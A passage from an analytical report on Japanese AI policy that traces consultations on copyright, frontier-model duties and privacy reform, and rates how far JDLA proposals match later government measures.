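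After the December meeting, individuals sent 4,217 comments on the draft report and organisations sent 340, according to the secretariat. About three-quarters of the individuals' comments concerned subjects such as false information and regulation. The Cabinet Office's *AI戦略会議（第13回）・AI制度研究会（第7回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2025) records that organisations often asked the government not to go too far with investigations or certification. The secretariat made some additions, including examples of rules on labelling AI content, but told the members that the substance had not changed.

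### News, publishing and copyright

News and publishing bodies had made their main objection in August 2023, a year before the Study Group was formed. In a joint statement reported by The Japan Times, the Japan Newspaper Publishers & Editors Association and bodies representing magazines, books and photographers said that AI companies were using large amounts of online material without asking or paying the copyright holders. They also said that Japanese law was more favourable to AI training than the law elsewhere.

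That law does not allow training that would "unreasonably prejudice the interests of the copyright owner". The four bodies found it unclear what this covered. They feared that AI systems could produce so much content, with no benefit to copyright holders, that the holders could not afford to continue their work. They also worried about training on pirated copies, and about users who might accidentally break the law when a system's output closely resembled an existing work. They asked the government to clarify the provision, consider changing the law and set up a forum for discussion.

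The government answered the request for clarification in March 2024, when a committee of the Agency for Cultural Affairs published its view of how copyright law applied to AI. The AI Strategy Team then said that rights holders and AI companies should use this document to understand their legal risks, and that rights holders should enforce their own rights. It added that technology and contracts, including payment agreements, could help where the law was not enough, and that officials would keep discussing the subject as cases accumulated.

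This was less than the publishers wanted. A photographer who does not know whether a company has trained on her pictures can hardly sue it or negotiate a fee. The Study Group touched on the subject on 12 September, when NTT's witness acknowledged concerns about AI trained on pirated material. He thought Japan could not solve the problem with its own laws alone and would need to work with other countries. The newspaper association later commented on the group's draft report. Okada's slides do not mention copyright.

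### Duties for the most capable models

Supporters of duties for the largest developers did not see themselves as opposing innovation. One Study Group member said in August that Japan should be cautious about new regulation, but proposed that developers regularly report how they manage risk and tell the government about serious incidents. The member's proposal would let companies that only offered or used AI stay under existing laws and guidelines. It was close to the LDP working group's draft but included fewer duties.

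Another member said that foreign companies changed the subject when the member told them Japan's AI guidelines carried no penalties. The largest companies did follow soft law, the member said, but Japan still needed some power to make developers hand over information.

The software industry group BSA (2024) had already replied to the draft law in April. It supported the draft's aims and co-regulation, but wanted rules to depend on the risks of each use. A system that helps decide who gets medical treatment deserves more scrutiny than one that arranges a doctor's appointments, even if both run on the same model. BSA also opposed compulsory outside testing, because auditors had few agreed standards and might see trade secrets. A separate team within the company could do the tests instead. BSA warned that broad reporting duties could flood regulators with documents.

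These are good reasons to keep the duties narrow. But internal testing lets the company control what the government learns, which was the problem in both of the drafters' scenarios.

Shuhei Fujimura, the witness from Preferred Networks, challenged the scenarios. He did not believe that foreign companies would give Japan information bearing on national security, even if a law required it. He preferred to reduce dependence on foreign models by promoting Japanese ones, for instance through government purchasing. When a member asked whether favouring domestic models might conflict with promoting innovation, Fujimura suggested limiting the preference to certain settings.

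He also objected to selecting models by size, since the quality of training data increasingly mattered more. The choice of threshold can change who has to comply. The AI Strategy Team noted that the EU planned extra duties for models trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations, while an American order then in force set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶. By common estimates, training OpenAI's GPT-4 had taken about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, which is above the European threshold but below the American one.

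Microsoft accepted that computing power might become a worse measure as smaller models improved. Its witness, Haruki Kojima, still preferred it for now because it matched foreign rules and data-centre operators could measure it without looking inside the model. He proposed licensing the operators and having them check that developers had notified the government. This partly answers Fujimura's doubt about enforcement, though it would do little about a model trained in a country without such a system. Microsoft is a large data-centre operator and might obtain a licence more easily than a smaller rival.

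## Which proposals appear in later government policy

This section rates each match between a JDLA proposal and later government policy as strong, moderate or weak, because policy can resemble an earlier proposal without being based on it. A match is strong if the government names JDLA or one of its officers as the source of the proposal. It is moderate if JDLA or an officer made a specific request and later policy includes substantially the same measure, which proves only that the proposal came first. It is weak if the proposal and the policy share only a general direction.

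| Proposal | Who made it | Later text | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Develop language models in Japan | Matsuo, to the LDP, February 2023 | AI Strategy Council's summary, May 2023; subsidies from 2023 | Moderate |
| Use AI to make up for slow digitisation | Matsuo, in the same slides | The same summary | Moderate |
| Train more people and spread the use of AI | JDLA, to the AI Policy Study Group, August 2024 | AI Promotion Act and AI Basic Plan, 2025 | Weak |
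| Share oversight among many actors | JDLA's governance study group, 2021–23 | AI business guidelines, 2024; Interim Report and AI Promotion Act, 2025 | Weak |
| Personal data (content unknown) | JDLA, to the privacy regulator, early 2025 | Amended privacy law, July 2026 | No rating |

None of these matches is strong. The LDP's white paper quoted Matsuo by name in 2023, but it was a party document rather than government policy. Both moderate matches are with slides Matsuo presented under the name of his university laboratory.

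### Japanese models and computing power

The eight members of the AI Strategy Council published *AIに関する暫定的な論点整理*, a provisional summary of AI issues, on 26 May 2023. They wrote it as experts after two weeks of discussion with officials and offered it to the government for reference.

The members wanted Japan to build its own capacity to develop generative AI as fast as possible. They argued that a country that took no part in development would lose access to the latest technical information and find it harder to understand the risks. They also worried that foreign suppliers might cut off AI services, and that Japan's "digital deficit", by some estimates already ¥4 trillion, would grow. This agrees with the first of Matsuo's three strategies, to develop large language models in Japan.

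The official translation of the AI Strategic Council's *Tentative Summary of AI Issues*, however, says it is "most important for the government to develop computing resources and data". Matsuo had asked for neither in his slides. Two other Council members are more likely sources: Hiroaki Kitano of Sony, who had spoken to the LDP on this subject in March, and Kunihiro Tanaka, president of the data-centre company Sakura Internet. The Council left model-building to private companies because it feared the government would slow them down. It wanted developers that took public money to accept more responsibility for transparency and for explaining how they handled risks.

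In June 2023 the economy ministry, METI, approved a subsidy of up to ¥6.8 billion for AI computing at Tanaka's company, Sakura Internet. In April 2024 it offered five companies up to ¥72.5 billion, including up to ¥50.1 billion for Sakura. The Council probably did not cause the first subsidy, which came only three weeks after its summary. The government had already made cloud computing eligible for such subsidies in December 2022, two months before Matsuo spoke to the party.

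METI's GENIAC programme, which began in February 2024, is closer to what Matsuo wanted. It helps developers pay for the computing power to train models. ABEJA and the University of Tokyo were among the first recipients, and Matsuo's laboratory led the university's project. JDLA's president and one of its directors therefore had a stake in the programme, but the grants are not evidence that they designed it. Matsuo had also proposed a model comparable to ChatGPT, while GENIAC divided its support among many teams, most of them building much smaller models.

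### Wider use and more training

The Council's summary is closer to Matsuo's third strategy, promoting the use of AI. In February he had hoped that AI would let Japan skip a stage of digitisation, but the LDP doubted this in April. In May the Council wrote that businesses in manufacturing, finance and medicine that had made poor use of digital technology might transform themselves in one go by using AI.

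The party's paper cannot be the source of this argument, and Matsuo, as the Council's chair, is the obvious candidate. But calling the match moderate slightly overstates it, because the members used the argument to explain why AI suited Japan and did not tie it to any particular measure. Elsewhere in the summary, they called data-sharing platforms extremely important for speeding up the use of AI, which is closer to the party's view that the digital groundwork comes first.

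JDLA's own statement on the subject is Ryutaro Okada's two slides from August 2024, which describe work that fitted existing policy. By then the Council had asked the government to revise its digital skills standards for generative AI, review how schools teach AI literacy and produce learning materials for all generations.

The AI Promotion Act makes the state responsible for training and education. On 23 December 2025, the cabinet adopted the AI Basic Plan that the Act requires, which lists "accelerating the use of AI" first among its groups of measures. Both are in line with what JDLA wanted, but they are weak evidence of its influence, because hardly anyone opposed training, and the LDP and the electronics association JEITA had made similar requests in 2023. A policy that recommended the G test, or required companies to employ certified staff, would be much stronger evidence, because few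 others had a reason to ask for it.

### Soft law and the AI Promotion Act

The Council's position on regulation changed little between 2023 and 2025. In the May 2023 summary, its members wanted AI companies to follow existing laws and guidelines first. They wanted the government to consider further measures only where these fell short, and to avoid excessive regulation. They also warned against treating hard law and soft law as an either-or choice. In December 2024, Matsuo praised this same idea in the draft Interim Report, nineteen months after his own Council had written it.

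In the final Interim Report of February 2025, the Council and the AI Policy Study Group proposed limiting new legal rules to problems that companies could not be expected to solve voluntarily. They also wanted the state to be able to investigate serious cases. On 28 May 2025, the Diet passed the AI Promotion Act, which broadly follows these proposals. The Act requires companies that develop or use AI to cooperate with government measures. The government can investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and then give the companies guidance or advice, but it cannot fine a company that refuses to cooperate.

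The law firm White & Case (2026), in *日本初の「AI法」が成立*, contrasted Japan's AI law with the EU's AI Act, which imposes wide-ranging duties and large fines. The firm did not consider the Japanese law a major change from the earlier soft-law approach.

JDLA had favoured industry-led minimum rules since 2021, which is consistent with the direction of later government policy. Its more distinctive argument concerned long supply chains. The AI business guidelines, which METI and the communications ministry first issued in April 2024 and updated in March 2025, give separate advice to developers, providers and business users of AI. But this division may not have come from JDLA, because the Council had already proposed sorting risks by developer, provider and user in May 2023. The communications ministry's older guidelines, which the Council cited, also addressed service providers and business users separately.

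JDLA took part in the consultation on the new guidelines. The two ministries list it in *「AI事業者ガイドライン案」に対するご意見及びその考え方*, their reply to comments received between 20 January and 19 February 2024. It was one of 47 organisations that together sent 441 comments, and individuals sent another 3,506. The association was commenting on a government text in its own name, which it is not known to have done in 2023. However, the list does not show what it asked for or whether the ministries changed anything as a result.

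### Personal data

Japan's general privacy law is the Act on the Protection of Personal Information (APPI). It normally requires a company to get a person's consent before passing their personal data to another company or collecting sensitive information such as their medical history.

This rule makes it harder to train AI. Hospitals that wanted to pool their records to train a model would have to ask every patient for consent. A developer that copies text from the web will probably also collect some sensitive information, and can hardly prove that a huge dataset contains none.

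The regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, suggested an exception to the consent requirement in January 2025 and explained its reasoning in *個人情報保護法の制度的課題に対する考え方について* (5 February 2025). Companies increasingly wanted to combine their data and analyse it together, and statistics pose little risk to individuals because they no longer correspond to any particular person. The commission therefore proposed that companies would not need consent to share personal data, or to collect sensitive information that was already public, as long as they used it only to produce statistics. AI development would qualify if it could be classed as producing statistics, on the grounds that training extracts general patterns from many people's records.

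JDLA responded to these plans. The commission's *寄せられた意見の概要* (2025), a summary of the opinions it had received by 16 April, lists JDLA among the 22 organisations and eight experts that responded. It does not attribute individual opinions. Web searches did not find JDLA's own submission, so what it requested remains unknown.

Other organisations published their opinions, so readers can trace them in the pooled summary. Keidanren, Japan's main business federation, complained in its opinion of 15 April 2025 that the purpose of some passages was unclear, and the summary repeats this almost word for word. It does the same with the opinion of the Japan Association of New Economy, another business federation, which wanted companies to bring examples of the uses they had in mind.

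The pooled opinions at least show what AI developers and their allies wanted. Several were requests that the commission, as a rule, treat generative AI as statistics and list any cases where it should not. One concern was that a finished model may retain traces of personal information. If even a small trace ruled out the exception, developers would have to anonymise their data first, and the model might learn less from it. Other opinions were objections to publishing details of each exchange of data, because a company testing a new product might not want to reveal its partner, and disclosure could bring bad press even when the risk to individuals was low.

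Doctors and consumer groups had other worries. One respondent warned that medical records with patients' names on them could leave a hospital without consent, which might damage patients' trust in their doctors. The same respondent asked who would check that the results no longer identified individuals, and who would be responsible if they did. Some respondents would accept the exception only with financial penalties and a right for consumer organisations to sue. One argued that the threat of penalties was needed to prevent other uses of the data, because it was hard to know in advance whether a recipient would use it only for statistics. Another respondent called for outside certification of recipients, because some might never intend to follow the rules.

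The commission kept the exception in its reform policy of 9 January 2026 but planned to limit it to cases that its own rules defined as low-risk, which is narrower than treating all generative AI as statistics. A company that misused data obtained under the exception would have to pay a surcharge equal to what it gained, but only if the case involved more than 1,000 people, the harm was not minor and the company had failed to take due care. The commission postponed lawsuits by consumer organisations. A surcharge that only takes back the profit is a modest deterrent, because a company that expects to be caught only some of the time can still expect to profit.

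The cabinet approved the bill on 7 April 2026. The bill does not mention generative AI by name, but the lawyer Masayuki Watanabe and colleagues (2026) write in *個人情報保護法等改正法案と生成AI* that its statistics exception matters most to developers. According to Watanabe's account of the Diet debate, the main dispute was whether companies should be able to obtain and share sensitive information without consent even when it included names and addresses.

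The bill has since become law. The upper house passed it on 10 July with votes from the LDP-led coalition and two opposition parties, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Eases Privacy Rules to Boost AI Development* (2026). The government promulgated it a week later. Most of the law will take effect within two years of promulgation, but some penalty provisions start on 17 January 2027, according to Watanabe's (渡邉, 2026) *令和8年改正個人情報保護法の公布*. PwC's *Amendments to Japan’s Act on the Protection of Personal Information* (2026) confirms that the final law includes the new fines and also covers foreign companies that handle data about people in Japan when offering goods or services there.

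Katsuya Uga, a leading scholar of information law, thought the bill balanced looser and stricter rules. In BUSINESS LAWYERS's *宇賀克也教授に聞く令和8年個人情報保護法改正* (2026), he most welcomed the stronger enforcement. The commission had issued only one emergency order in twenty years because the legal conditions were strict, and the amendment relaxes those conditions. He would also have let the commission issue orders without first making a formal recommendation.

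The detailed rules may disappoint some of the companies that had asked for less publicity. In October, *AI developers in Japan face web disclosures to train on data* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the draft would require each exempt exchange of data to have a web page naming both parties.

JDLA may have asked for any of this, or for something else. Its opinion also came after the commission had proposed the exception, so the opinion cannot have been the source of the idea. A request from JDLA in late 2024, when the commission's staff interviewed eleven experts and seventeen organisations, would have been early enough, but no text of one has been found.

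The commission's reform policy covers how developers obtain their data. It does not address whether the finished model itself counts as personal information, a question Matsuo raised in April 2024.

### Other explanations

Keidanren has a better claim than JDLA to have influenced the privacy reform. In April 2025 it wrote that the commission had set out the overall issues partly at Keidanren's request. A year earlier, Keidanren and seven other business bodies, not including JDLA, had made joint requests to the commission in *個人情報保護法の3年ごと見直しに対する意見* (経団連など8団体, 2024). They wanted clearer definitions of the many legal categories of personal data, and an end to automatic reviews of the law every three years, which they feared would only add new rules. In the pooled opinions of 2025, one respondent called the exception for AI development a proposal that industry had long awaited. Because so many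 companies were asking for easier use of data, JDLA may have made little difference.

The simplest explanation for the soft-law approach in later policy is that the ministries were already using it. They had relied on voluntary guidelines since 2019, before JDLA's governance study group first met, and the officials who worked with the Council in 2023 came from the same ministries.

The two moderate matches are harder to dismiss, because Matsuo chaired the Council that wrote the later summary. But seven other members and a team of officials also worked on it, and the LDP had asked the government in April to keep investing in domestic models. Matsuo may have brought the idea to the Council, or the other members may have already agreed with it.

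He and Arisa Ema, another member, could also have carried JDLA's views into the Council. The best evidence would be the Council taking up an idea that JDLA had adopted and few others shared, most likely the "AI governance ecosystem", which Ema's study group had developed. The Council did suggest that the government consider third-party certification and audits, both parts of the ecosystem, when it revised its guidelines. But the members linked this suggestion to work under way in other countries, where both were already common proposals, and did not mention insurers or accident investigators, the more unusual parts of JDLA's plan.
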